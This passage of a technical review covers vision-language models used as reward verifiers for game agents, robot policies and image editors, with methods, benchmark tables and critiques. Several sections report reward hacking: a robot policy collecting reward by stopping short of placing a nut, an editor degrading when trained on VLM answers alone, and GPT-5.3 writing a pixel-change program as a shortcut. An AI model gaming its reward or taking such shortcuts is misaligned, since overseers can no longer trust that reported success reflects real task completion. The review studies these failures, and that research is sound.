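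Under the old scheme, three near misses at 0.75 each would have been enough to pass the limit of 2.0 and move on to the next instruction. BiMI gives them no reward. The subtraction reduces the reward when the verifier keeps accepting the same instruction whatever the agent does, but a rare false positive still earns almost the full reward.

The team set the threshold q from a sample of correctly matched pairs, aiming to accept at least 90% of them. The published pseudocode instead sets q at the 90th percentile of their scores, which would accept only about 10%. The fine-tuned CLIP models recognised 95% to 98% of true matches in testing, so the stated aim is probably closer than the pseudocode to what the team did.

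A strict threshold also helps with newer models. *VLAW* (2026) fine-tuned the generative VLM Qwen3-VL-4B to judge robot videos and found its plain yes/no answers too optimistic. Accepting a video only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled videos.

BiMI raised the average score by 67% with Pixl2R and by 22% with ELLM-. The individual games look less uniform.

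| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI, curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, BiMI, curiosity | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from MiniGrid, where Pixl2R's score tripled. The gains in Montezuma's Revenge, 14% and 4%, are within the reported error margins. In Crafter, BiMI lowered the scores by 15% and 12%. The agent there has to drink repeatedly to survive, and the subtraction reduces the reward for frequent events. Without the subtraction, the threshold and one-time reward raised Crafter scores by 14% and 3%.

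BiMI alone also scored below curiosity alone in every game. Combining the two in Montezuma's Revenge raised the score to more than 50% above curiosity alone, probably because the few remaining rewards marked real progress and curiosity kept the agent exploring in between. In MiniGrid the combination only matched curiosity alone, and in Crafter it did worse than PPO alone.

### Asking for comparisons instead of scores

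BiMI filters a noisy score after the verifier produces it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead ask the VLM an easier question. In *RL-VLM-F*, they show a generative VLM two pictures from the agent's attempts and ask which is closer to the goal. Unlike Huang's team, they use the VLM zero-shot.

The VLM first describes and compares the two pictures, and then turns its own description into a label: 0 for the first picture, 1 for the second, or −1 if it sees no difference or is unsure. The program discards pairs labelled −1. A small network then learns to give every picture a reward r that fits the remaining labels, according to the Bradley–Terry model:

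P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the model predicts that the VLM will prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make these predictions match the labels. The agent learns from this network, so it doesn't need to call the VLM at each step. From time to time, the program collects new comparisons, updates the network and recalculates the rewards of all stored experience. A mediocre attempt that earned a high reward early on can therefore have its reward lowered once the agent produces better ones.

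Wang and colleagues tested *RL-VLM-F* on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and folding a cloth. They used Gemini-Pro for six tasks and GPT-4V for the cloth task, which Gemini-Pro judged poorly. The method beat both CLIP rewards and scores requested directly from the VLM on every task. On six tasks, it matched or beat an agent trained on comparisons derived from the simulator's true reward. In three tasks, they made the simulated robot arm transparent so that the VLM could see the object clearly.

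The VLM's choices were more accurate when the pictures differed more in progress. The resulting reward was still noisy and often dipped during a successful attempt, but in two of the three tasks examined, the reward peaked where progress was greatest. Asking the VLM for scores instead failed outright on the drawer task, because it gave most pictures a 0 and the network learned to predict 0 for everything.

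The method has trouble with longer tasks. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it succeeded in every evaluated attempt at six simpler tasks but in only 29% to 53% of attempts at four Minecraft tasks. They also found that the learned reward for the same expert recording changed considerably between two points in training. Their method adds a second network that compares the current picture with an earlier one. It rewards progress only if the network picks the current picture with high confidence, whichever picture is shown first. With both rewards, success in Minecraft rose to between 52% and 95%.

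### Ratings with corrections for bad labels

A comparison carries little information, and two equally bad pictures may carry none. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, therefore returned to judging attempts one at a time. Their method, ERL-VLM, asks Gemini-1.5-Pro to describe a picture or a short stretch of an attempt and then to rate it, for example as bad, average or good. A reward network learns to reproduce the ratings. It adds up its rewards for the stretch, rescales the total to a number R between 0 and 1, and gives rating i the probability

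P(i) ∝ exp(−(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁))

where bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper limits of that rating. If R lies between them, the product is negative and the exponent positive, which makes the rating more likely.

Early in training, almost all examples are bad, so many batches contain only bad ones. A network trained on such batches learns to predict "bad" every time, much as Wang's score network learned to output 0. Luu and colleagues therefore include examples of every rating in each batch and give rare ratings more weight.

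They also changed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, to limit the damage from wrong ratings. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log P, where P is the probability the network gives to the VLM's rating. This loss changes at a rate of 100 per unit of probability when P is 1%, but only 2 when P is 50%. A wrong rating therefore affects training most when the network is confident in the right one. The replacement, mean absolute error, equals 2(1 − P) and changes at a rate of 2 for any P. In tests on the robot tasks, this change helped more than the corrections for imbalance.

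ERL-VLM did best on two of three robot-arm tasks and on all four kinds of household chore in a simulated kitchen. On the third arm task, opening a drawer, pairwise preferences did about as well. All methods started the kitchen tasks with three human demonstrations each. The budget of 1,500 queries came to only 75 per chore, which favours ratings, because each rating gives more information than a comparison. Luu and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier soccer result for preferences. On a real robot, a policy trained on recorded demonstrations with ERL-VLM's rewards opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, against 37% with a reward only at the end and 23% with plain imitation.

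The ratings behind these results were often wrong. Luu and colleagues asked Gemini to rate the same successful attempts ten times and compared the good and bad ratings with the simulator's record. Accuracy was 90% for sweeping a puck into a hole, 67% for soccer and 65% for the drawer. It varied by only about four percentage points between repeats. They take this as a sign that the inconsistencies are minor, but it also suggests that much of the error is systematic. When they tried two or four rating levels for the drawer, Gemini sometimes rated a fully successful state as bad. Such false negatives did less harm than false positives in the experiments with games and the robot arm.

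## Robot videos: progress reported where there was none

A rating of "average" can cover very different attempts, so many robotics researchers ask the VLM for a finer score. The VLM receives an instruction and a video of a robot, and returns the robot's progress as a number from 0 to 1. For "put the lid on the pot", the opening frame should score 0, the closed pot 1, and a gripper carrying the lid something in between. Developers use these scores to reward a policy, to select the best parts of recorded demonstrations, or to filter robot videos made by a generative model.

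All of these uses require low scores for failed attempts. But zero-shot VLMs tend to report progress in almost any robot video, even when the robot achieves nothing. This success bias is a systematic error that produces false positives.

### Shuffling the frames

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found the bias when they showed Gemini-1.5-Pro the frames of a video in order and asked for a completion percentage for each one. The percentages rose steadily whether or not the robot succeeded. They suspect that the order itself acts as a cue, because VLMs learn from videos whose frames are in sequence.

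Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes the cue.

1. Take 30 frames from the video.
2. Show the VLM the first frame as a reference point. Without it, many videos would make equal sense in reverse.
3. Show the frames in random order, together with the instruction, and ask for a completion percentage for each.
4. Put the percentages back in the order of the video.

To test the result, Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the percentages and the times of the frames. It is 1 if the percentages rise throughout and −1 if they fall throughout. An expert's demonstration should score close to 1, and a clumsy or failed attempt lower. On 250 difficult two-armed tasks, such as folding a dress, the median VOC for human demonstrations was only 0.12. It rose to 0.37 when the VLM was also given one solved example of the task.

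The team also used VOC to judge success, accepting an attempt if its VOC exceeded 0.5. On six simulated tasks, this method was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking the VLM directly whether the robot had succeeded. Of the attempts this method accepted, 29% were failures, compared with 67% of those the VLM accepted when asked directly.

On real robots, the team trained policies on recorded demonstrations and gave more weight to actions that were followed by a higher score. Success increased on four of seven tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on two. On the two that got worse, the overhead camera didn't show the robot's progress clearly, and VOC was lowest, at 0.09 and 0.19.

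### The probability of "True"

GVL requires a VLM that can keep track of 30 shuffled frames and write 30 sensible numbers, which smaller open models do badly. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, read a token probability instead. Their prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task, and asks whether the statement is true. The reward after *t* frames is

r_t = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction)

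The program repeats the question with longer and longer stretches of the video to produce a progress curve. If the probability of "True" rises from 1% to 50% during an attempt, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.7.

In the team's own tests, TOPReward reached a VOC of 0.94 with Qwen3-VL-8B on 497 successful robot episodes, while GVL reached 0.32 with the same model. On a real robot arm, with policies trained on 50 demonstrations per task, weighting the demonstrations by TOPReward improved the policy on all six tasks. The score for placing a doll in a box, for example, rose from 7 to 10 out of 10.

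TOPReward is sensitive to prompt formatting, however. When Chen and colleagues wrapped the prompt in the usual chat template, VOC fell from 0.95 to 0.50. Gemini's interface imposes such a template, which may partly explain why TOPReward did worse than GVL on Gemini-2.5-Pro.

A high VOC on successful videos also gives little information about failures. A counter that returned only the frame number would score a perfect 1. Chen and colleagues recognise this and report two further tests. When they paired successful videos with the wrong instructions, the average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, so the score does depend on the task. They also compared 150 successful attempts with 129 failed ones, and the successful attempt scored higher in about 94% of the possible success–failure pairs. But this test used a different score, which combines the change in the VLM's answer over the video with a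 separate yes/no question about the whole video, so the result doesn't show that r_t alone can tell success from failure.

In *Robometer*, another team (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) collected 976 robot videos at three universities and tested whether each verifier's final scores put failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so guessing gives 0. TOPReward scored 0.13 and GVL 0.19, both only slightly better than guessing. Without ties, 0.13 means that about 57% of pairs were in the right order.

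### A nut that never reached the peg

A policy that trains on such a verifier can learn to exploit it. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a simulated robot collected more and more reward without completing its task, Assemble-Nut, which requires an arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, Qwen3-VL-8B received five frames from the attempt so far and output 1 for finished or 0 for unfinished. It often output 1 too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut.

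On clips from successful demonstrations, the verifier accepted 5.3% of those showing an unfinished task but only 0.6% of those showing a finished one. A policy could therefore get more reward by stopping short of the peg than by placing the nut on it. This is a clear case of reward hacking, but it doesn't show how much harm false positives do on their own, because the verifier also missed nearly every success.

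The remedy in the paper, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before the policy starts training.

1. Collect a few successful demonstrations, three in simulation or ten on a real robot, and label each step as finished or unfinished.
2. Cut each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at different steps.
3. Let the verifier judge the clips with the current instruction.
4. Show a second VLM a demonstration, the error rates and five of the mistakes, and ask it for a better instruction.
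5. Keep the new instruction if it scores higher, and repeat 100 times.

An instruction's score is the share of unfinished clips that the verifier rejects, plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips that it accepts. Cutting the false positive rate by one percentage point therefore raises the score as much as going from accepting no finished clips to accepting all of them. An instruction that makes the VLM reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely recovers once it finds one, so the program runs the search ten times and keeps the best result.

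| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Can into bin | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull box with stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Square nut onto peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The zeros come from the same clips that guided the search, so new videos would probably produce some false positives. The rewritten instructions still led to better policies, raising success rates by up to 40% on four simulated tasks. A real robot arm learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a reward computed from the gripper's true position. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. Like BiMI's strict threshold, the search gives up some true rewards to avoid false ones. The missed rewards probably did little harm because the policies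 also learned from the demonstrations.

Some of the new instructions don't match what the videos show. One calls a blue stick red, and another requires a box to be lifted off the table when the task is to put the cover on it. Such wording may suit how the VLM processes these particular videos, but it could stop working with a different camera or lighting.

### Teaching a verifier with failures

Another remedy is to train the verifier on robot videos, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successes into failures by cutting videos off before the end and by pairing videos with different instructions, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 examples to score whole attempts from 1 to 5.

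Without these artificial failures, the average error of the smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the team's benchmark. The larger model, with 8 billion, had an error of 0.67, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialised for robots. Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward and tested each policy 20 times.

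| Source of reward | Move toy monkey | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, zero-shot | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human verdicts | 75% | 90% |

A quarter-point difference in average error went with a large difference in what the robot learned. In simulation, too, more accurate verifiers produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

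Liang and colleagues trained their verifier, Robometer, on more than a million attempts, including real failures. Because it is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt represents, they didn't give failures progress scores. Robometer learns those scores from expert demonstrations. It also trains on pairs of videos, where it learns only which attempt is better. The team also reversed parts of successful videos to show progress being undone.

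Robometer's τ was 0.31 with progress scores alone. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and also adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. VOC stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout, so it did not reflect the improvement.

RoboReward still erred toward reporting success. When Liang and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter version to train a real arm, the model often gave the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% when Robometer supplied the reward.

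### Describing the video before scoring it

In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that better prompting can remove much of the bias without training. In their opening example, they gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward at each step. GPT-5.3 wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed from one frame to the next and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1, so a robot waving its arm about would have earned a high reward.

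Memmel and colleagues call this confirmation bias and attribute it to training on human feedback, which makes models reluctant to contradict a user. They may be right, but one example can't establish that. The program would have been just as useless if the instruction had been correct, so the model may simply have taken a shortcut.

Their method, Describe and Assess (D&A), keeps the instruction away from the model that describes the video.

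1. A VLM sees the video and the instruction, and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. A separate call to a VLM receives the frames and the list, but not the instruction. It describes what the robot and the objects do in each frame. The prompt tells it not to guess what the robot is trying to accomplish.
3. A last call receives the instruction and the written description, but no images. It writes down what the scene would look like if the task were complete.
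4. In the same call, it gives each frame a percentage of progress towards that state. Progress may fall, and it is zero throughout if none of the required objects is in the scene.

The list is necessary because a describer that is given no information about the task may leave out the one object that matters. But the model that writes the list is given the instruction, so the list's wording could still reveal part of the task.

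In one test, the robot had to measure out exactly 16 grams of coffee beans and stopped pouring at 14.8. D&A stated the exact requirement, noted the shortfall and gave a final score of 92%. That score is reasonable as a measure of progress but generous as a reward, because a policy could collect nearly all of the reward without completing the task.

For their main training experiment, Memmel and colleagues told a real robot to put the fruit in the bowl. The starting policy kept grabbing an ice cream cone instead of the banana and succeeded in 10% of attempts. D&A gave no reward for the cone and rising rewards for handling the banana, and the success rate reached 100% in about 90 minutes. TOPReward scored both objects highly, and the policy trained with it ended at 5%. Some of the gap may be due to the different underlying models. D&A used Gemini 3 Flash, while TOPReward used a Qwen model with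 8 billion parameters.

D&A can also give its assessment in words. A language model that writes programs for a simulated robot solved 40.6% of tasks when given its earlier programs and told whether they had worked. With D&A's explanations of what had gone wrong, it solved 51.4%.

### How much the method adds to the model

Memmel and colleagues built a benchmark of 54 videos of a two-armed robot attempting tasks such as stacking five blocks or pressing the enter key. Half of the videos show failures. The table shows Kendall's τ on this benchmark and on the videos that Liang and colleagues collected.

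| Verifier | Trained on robot videos | Liang and colleagues' videos | Memmel and colleagues' videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | No | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| GVL | No | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RoboReward | Yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Plain prompt, Gemini 3 Flash | No | – | 0.44 |
| Robometer | Yes | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| D&A, Gemini 3 Flash | No | – | 0.67 |
| D&A, GPT-6 Astra | No | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| D&A, Gemini 4 Argon | No | 0.73 | – |

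The plain prompt, which has Gemini 3 Flash estimate progress in a single call, does surprisingly well. It matches RoboReward and easily outperforms GVL, which used the same Gemini model on this benchmark. Shuffling the frames seems to have hurt GVL. The plain prompt also had a higher VOC than D&A (0.96 against 0.91), but it was much worse at separating success from failure.

With the newest models, it is harder to tell how much D&A contributes. On Liang and colleagues' videos, Gemini 4 Argon did as well with a plain prompt as with D&A. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google trained the model on these videos, since D&A still helped it considerably on their own benchmark. On RoboReward's benchmark, GPT-6 Astra with D&A had an average error of 0.63 points, the same as the older GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt and its highest reasoning setting.

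To find out which steps matter, the team tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on Liang and colleagues' videos with parts of the method removed. The plain prompt scored 0.486. Asking for a success criterion raised the score to 0.561. Also separating description from scoring lowered it to 0.457, and then adding the list of objects raised it to 0.626. The full method gained 0.14 over the plain prompt, with a little over half of that coming from the success criterion. The paper's text reports larger gains, 0.18 for the criterion and 0.26 for the full method, which don't match the scores in its table.

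The blind description, which gives the method its name, adds only 0.065 to what the criterion achieves. Switching Gemini 3.5 Flash from medium to low reasoning effort, a change unrelated to the method, made a larger difference, raising D&A's score from 0.517 to 0.609. So the evidence for writing down a success criterion first is reasonably good, but the evidence for hiding the instruction is weaker than the shirt example suggests.

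### Zero-shot prompts or robot training

Published comparisons are a poor guide to which approach is better, because nearly every verifier wins on its developers' own benchmark. TOPReward beat Robometer on videos collected by TOPReward's team, with a VOC of 0.94 against 0.86, but lost badly on Robometer's videos. The evidence for D&A is stronger than for most, because with GPT-6 Astra it also beat Robometer on Robometer's own test videos.

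To train verifiers, many developers, including Robometer's, label the frames of a successful demonstration by elapsed time, so that the halfway point counts as 50% progress. *ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this practice because a robot may spend half the video trying to grasp a cup. It instead divides each task into stages, gives each stage a share of the total progress, and spreads that share over the stage's frames according to how much the picture changes. This is close to the pixel measure in GPT-5.3's program, except that the stages limit how much progress movement alone can add.

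They trained a small model, ProcVLM, on these labels and tested it on successful and failed attempts by real robots that were not in its training data. The scores below are correlations between each verifier's verdicts and the true outcomes.

| Verifier | Correlation with true outcome | Processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.45 | 139 s |
| Qwen3.5-27B, zero-shot | 0.57 | 1,188 s |
| ProcVLM | 0.67 | 50 s |
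| ProcVLM, one demonstration per task | 0.79 | 81 s |

A general model with no robot training did better here than Robometer, which was trained on a million attempts. Robot training can also fail to carry over to simulation. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, policies trained on RoboReward's scores never solved any of four simulated tasks, while those trained with the plain zero-shot question and those trained with GVL each had some successes.

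Speed is the main argument for small trained verifiers. D&A takes 24 to 58 seconds and costs 1.5 to 6 cents per attempt, depending on the model. Scoring 10,000 attempts one after another with Gemini 3.1 Pro would take 66 hours and cost about $350. D&A also needs the whole video before it can start scoring. Robometer scores each frame as it arrives, so it can end an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds, and a person only has to put the objects back.

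For ranking finished attempts, a strong general model with a written success criterion now looks like the better starting point, particularly for new objects or unusual instructions. It improves whenever a better model comes out, whereas a trained verifier has to be retrained. But D&A can only score details included in its description. Memmel and colleagues expect it to struggle where success depends on exact distances or positions, such as when a peg has to sit a few millimetres deeper in its hole.

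## Image editing learned from yes/no answers and a realism constraint

In October 2025, Kumari and colleagues introduced NP-Edit (No-Pair Edit), an image editor trained on the gradient of a VLM's yes/no answers. The robots and game agents learned only from scores, while the gradient also shows how to improve each image.

Developers usually train image-editing models on pairs of images from before and after an edit, which are rare online. Older editing models can generate these pairs, but a new model trained on them also learns the older models' artifacts. Video frames provide real pairs, but only for changes that happen in videos.

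NP-Edit needs only the original photograph and an instruction. A VLM, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote instructions for about three million photographs, covering ten kinds of edit such as adding or removing an object, changing a colour and replacing the background. It also discarded instructions that made no sense for the photograph and wrote a caption describing how the edited image should look.

The editor started as a text-to-image generator with two billion parameters. The team added the photograph as a second input and briefly trained the model to reproduce that photograph before training it to edit.

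### Two questions with known answers

After each attempted edit, another VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whose weights stay fixed, answers two yes/no questions. One is whether the "editing instruction has been executed in the second image". The other is whether "the second image is exactly the same as the first image", apart from changes the instruction requires. For a successful edit, the answer to both should be Yes.

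If the editor were trained on only one of these questions, it could get a yes without doing the task. Told to make the car red, it could satisfy the preservation question by returning the photograph unchanged, or the editing question by drawing a different street with a red car in it.

For removals, the question is whether the image still contains the object, so the correct answer is No. In a visual comparison, an editing model trained with this direct question removed objects better than one trained with the general question about the instruction.

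The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = −Σ log σ(ℓ_correct − ℓ_opposite)

The sum runs over the two questions. Each ℓ is a logit, the raw score that a language model gives a token before converting it into a probability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between two logits into a probability. If Yes is correct and its logit is 1 higher than that of No, the probability of Yes is 0.73 and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31.

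| Logit difference | Probability of the right answer | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last column is the rate at which the loss falls as the difference grows. It equals 1 minus the probability, so edits that the VLM confidently accepts have little effect on training. For example, if the VLM gives a confident Yes to a street where the van turned red instead of the car, the loss does little to correct the mistake. Under GRPO, the same false positive would earn a high score and make red vans more likely. With this loss, a confident false negative is worse than a confident false positive, because it pushes the editor strongly away from a correct edit. The editor can still drift towards images that the VLM wrongly accepts, since any change that makes the right answer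 more probable lowers the loss.

### From the answer to the editor's weights

The gradient reaches the editor by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each part of a network affects its output.

1. The editor produces an image, and the VLM computes the logits for Yes and No. This takes one pass through the VLM per question, because it doesn't have to write any text.
2. The program calculates how the loss depends on the difference between the logits.
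3. It works backwards through the VLM's language model and vision encoder to the pixels. Each pixel now has a direction of change that would lower the loss.
4. It continues backwards through the editor and calculates how each of the editor's weights affected those pixels.
5. It adjusts the editor's weights slightly and leaves the VLM's weights as they are.

If one door of the car is still blue, the gradient can concentrate on the pixels of that door. A score of 0.7 for the whole image would not show which part was wrong. But the VLM has to stay in GPU memory throughout training. Edit-R1, the reinforcement learning method behind UniWorld-V2, uses only the VLM's scores, so it doesn't need access to the VLM's internals.

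### Why the editor takes only four steps

A diffusion model's early guesses at the finished image are blurry. Kumari and colleagues show examples from a 28-step generator in which these guesses made the VLM's answers unreliable, but they don't measure how often it erred. A single-step editor produced lower-quality images, so they chose four steps.

Ordinary diffusion training also starts from finished images. NP-Edit has no finished edits, so the editor makes its own. It first predicts an edited image x̂ directly from pure noise. The program then mixes this prediction with fresh noise ε:

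x_t = (1 − t)x̂ + tε

Here t is the share of noise, set to 0.90, 0.70 or 0.47. The editor predicts the finished image again from x_t, and the VLM judges this second prediction. The gradient passes back through both predictions. In some rounds t is 1, and the VLM judges the first prediction directly.

A four-step editor is convenient but probably not essential. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) applied VLM gradients to Flux Dev, a generator run with 28 steps. It added some noise to images Flux had already made, used Flux to denoise them in one pass, and gave the VLM the result.

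### Keeping the images realistic

Neither question covers whether the image looks real, so Kumari and colleagues added distribution matching distillation (DMD). Yin, Gharbi and colleagues developed DMD to make image generators faster, and cut the time per image from 2.59 seconds to 0.09 (*One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, 2023). NP-Edit uses DMD to train a four-step editor and to keep that editor's images realistic.

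DMD adds two models to the editor. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original text-to-image generator. The auxiliary model starts as another copy but keeps training on the editor's output, so it learns what the editor's images typically look like.

1. The editor produces an edited image, and the program adds random noise to it.
2. The teacher receives the noisy image and the caption of the desired result, and predicts the clean image.
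3. The auxiliary model receives the same inputs and makes its own prediction.
4. The program compares the predictions and adjusts the editor so that its image moves towards the teacher's prediction and away from the auxiliary model's.
5. The auxiliary model trains ten times on new output from the editor before the next adjustment.

Suppose the editor makes cars too bright. For one pixel, the auxiliary model predicts a brightness of 0.93, because the editor's cars are usually that bright, and the teacher predicts 0.80. The program uses the difference of 0.13 to darken the pixel. Once the editor's images are distributed like the teacher's, both models make the same prediction and the adjustment disappears.

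This difference approximates the gradient of a KL divergence:

KL = E[log p_editor(x) − log p_teacher(x)]

The average E runs over the editor's images, and p is the probability of image x under each model. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a whole image, but training needs only their gradients. The gradient of log p points from x towards more probable images, and a diffusion model estimates that direction when it removes noise. It is proportional to the predicted clean image, μ, minus the noisy one. Both models receive the same noisy image, which therefore cancels out:

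∇KL ≈ E[w(μ_auxiliary − μ_teacher) · ∂x/∂θ]

Here w is a positive weight that depends on the noise level, and ∂x/∂θ describes how the editor's weights θ affect its image.

Using the teacher alone would push every image towards the most typical ones. In a toy example by Yin and colleagues, all outputs collapsed onto the nearest peak of the target distribution. Adding the auxiliary model spread the outputs around that peak, but they still missed a second peak. Yin and colleagues fixed this with an extra loss, which needed thousands of images precomputed by the teacher. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024) dropped that loss, and the average brightness of the images then kept fluctuating because the auxiliary model lagged behind the generator. Updating the auxiliary model five times for each generator update restored stability.

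The teacher never receives the original photograph. If the caption is "a red car on a street", any realistic image of a red car on a street satisfies the realism term. The term therefore helps the editor follow instructions, but it can't measure whether the editor preserved the rest of the photograph.

The two terms together give the update

θ ← θ − η(0.01 · ∇L + 0.5 · ∇KL)

where η sets the size of each step. The weights don't mean that realism counts fifty times as much as the VLM's answers, since the two gradients can differ greatly in size. For a related task, placing an object from a photograph in a new scene, the team raised the weight of the realism term to 2.

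### What each term contributes

Kumari and colleagues tested NP-Edit on GEdit-Bench, a collection of real users' editing requests. GPT-4o, another VLM, gave each edit two ratings from 0 to 10, one for how well it followed the instruction and one for how good the image looked. Each edit's score is the square root of the product of its two ratings, and the overall score is the average across all images.

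| Training | Instruction | Image quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 6.16 | 7.69 | 6.10 |
| Realism term alone | 4.93 | 7.51 | 4.93 |
| VLM term alone | 2.03 | 3.48 | 1.93 |
| Both, without the preservation question | 5.70 | 7.67 | 5.76 |
| Both, with logits of all tokens in the loss | 5.95 | 7.64 | 5.89 |

With the VLM term alone, image quality gradually declined and training eventually diverged. The instruction rating also fell far below the rating achieved with the realism term and no VLM feedback. Kumari and colleagues attribute the decline to optimizing the editor only for the VLM reward, which would make it reward hacking. Unstable training may also have caused some of the damage, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

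Gradients may make this kind of hacking easier. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares it to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image greatly raise a classifier's score without adding anything meaningful. A gradient through the VLM points directly to such changes. But *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that generators trained with reinforcement learning also earned high scores with unrealistic, artifact-heavy images, under many different rewards.

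The realism term alone did about as well as the full method on some kinds of edit, such as colour changes, because a caption that mentions a red car is enough to specify the colour for the teacher. The realism term alone failed at removals. If the edit is to remove a cat from a sofa, the caption would describe only a sofa, and an image of a sofa with a cat on it still fits that description fairly well. The VLM's feedback, by contrast, comes from a direct question about the cat.

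Adding the preservation question raised the overall score by 0.34, but it doesn't guarantee that details stay the same. Kumari and colleagues found that VLMs struggle to notice small changes, so faces or textures could change. They tried two stricter constraints. Penalising visible differences from the original photograph reduced the overall score to 4.52 and made removals fail completely, because removing something visibly changes the photograph. Having the editor undo its own edit and comparing the result with the original worked better, but still lowered the score to about 5.2. NP-Edit also fails when asked to move objects, where the VLM's feedback is unreliable.

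### A weak verifier can be worse than none

The choice of VLM mattered more than most other settings.

| VLM used in training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None (realism term alone) | 4.93 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion parameters | 4.59 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 6.10 |
| InternVL, 2 billion | 5.45 |
| InternVL, 14 billion | 5.89 |

Within each family, the larger model gave better results. But size wasn't the only factor, since LLaVA with 7 billion parameters beat InternVL with 14 billion. The editor did worse with feedback from the smallest LLaVA than with no VLM feedback. The difference of 0.34 is small, but it suggests that a poor verifier can cancel out some of what the editor learns from the realism term.

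Kumari and colleagues also compared their method with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that Liu and colleagues developed for image generators. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, so the team first trained an editor on pairs. Both methods started from this editor and used the same VLM, and each had 32 GPUs for two and a half days.

| Editor | Instruction | Image quality | Overall |
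|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pairs | 3.91 | 5.70 | 3.64 |
| Then Flow-GRPO | 4.55 | 5.47 | 4.19 |
| Then NP-Edit | 6.08 | 7.83 | 6.06 |

NP-Edit clearly beat Flow-GRPO, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from using gradients. For Flow-GRPO, the VLM wrote a score from 0 to 9 for the success of the edit, and the prompt had no separate question about preservation. Written scores had also done worse than the probability of Yes in the UniWorld Team's test. NP-Edit also had the realism term. Training from the original generator with that term alone reached 4.93, more than Flow-GRPO's 4.19. A fairer test would give both methods the same questions and realism term.

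All of these scores come from GPT-4o, which may share blind spots with the VLM that trained the editor. People also compared the finished NP-Edit with other editors, giving 500 responses for each comparison. All the editors ran in four steps, although most of the others normally take 28 or 50. People preferred NP-Edit's image quality in 72% to 80% of responses. On following the instruction while preserving the photograph, NP-Edit was roughly level with the three editors trained on pairs, winning 48% to 56% of responses. GPT-4o's ratings had shown the same pattern, which makes them more believable for the finished editor, but people did not judge the versions with parts removed.

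With its usual 50 steps, the much larger Qwen-Image-Edit scored 7.36, so NP-Edit does not match the best editors trained on pairs.

### The same questions for 3D objects

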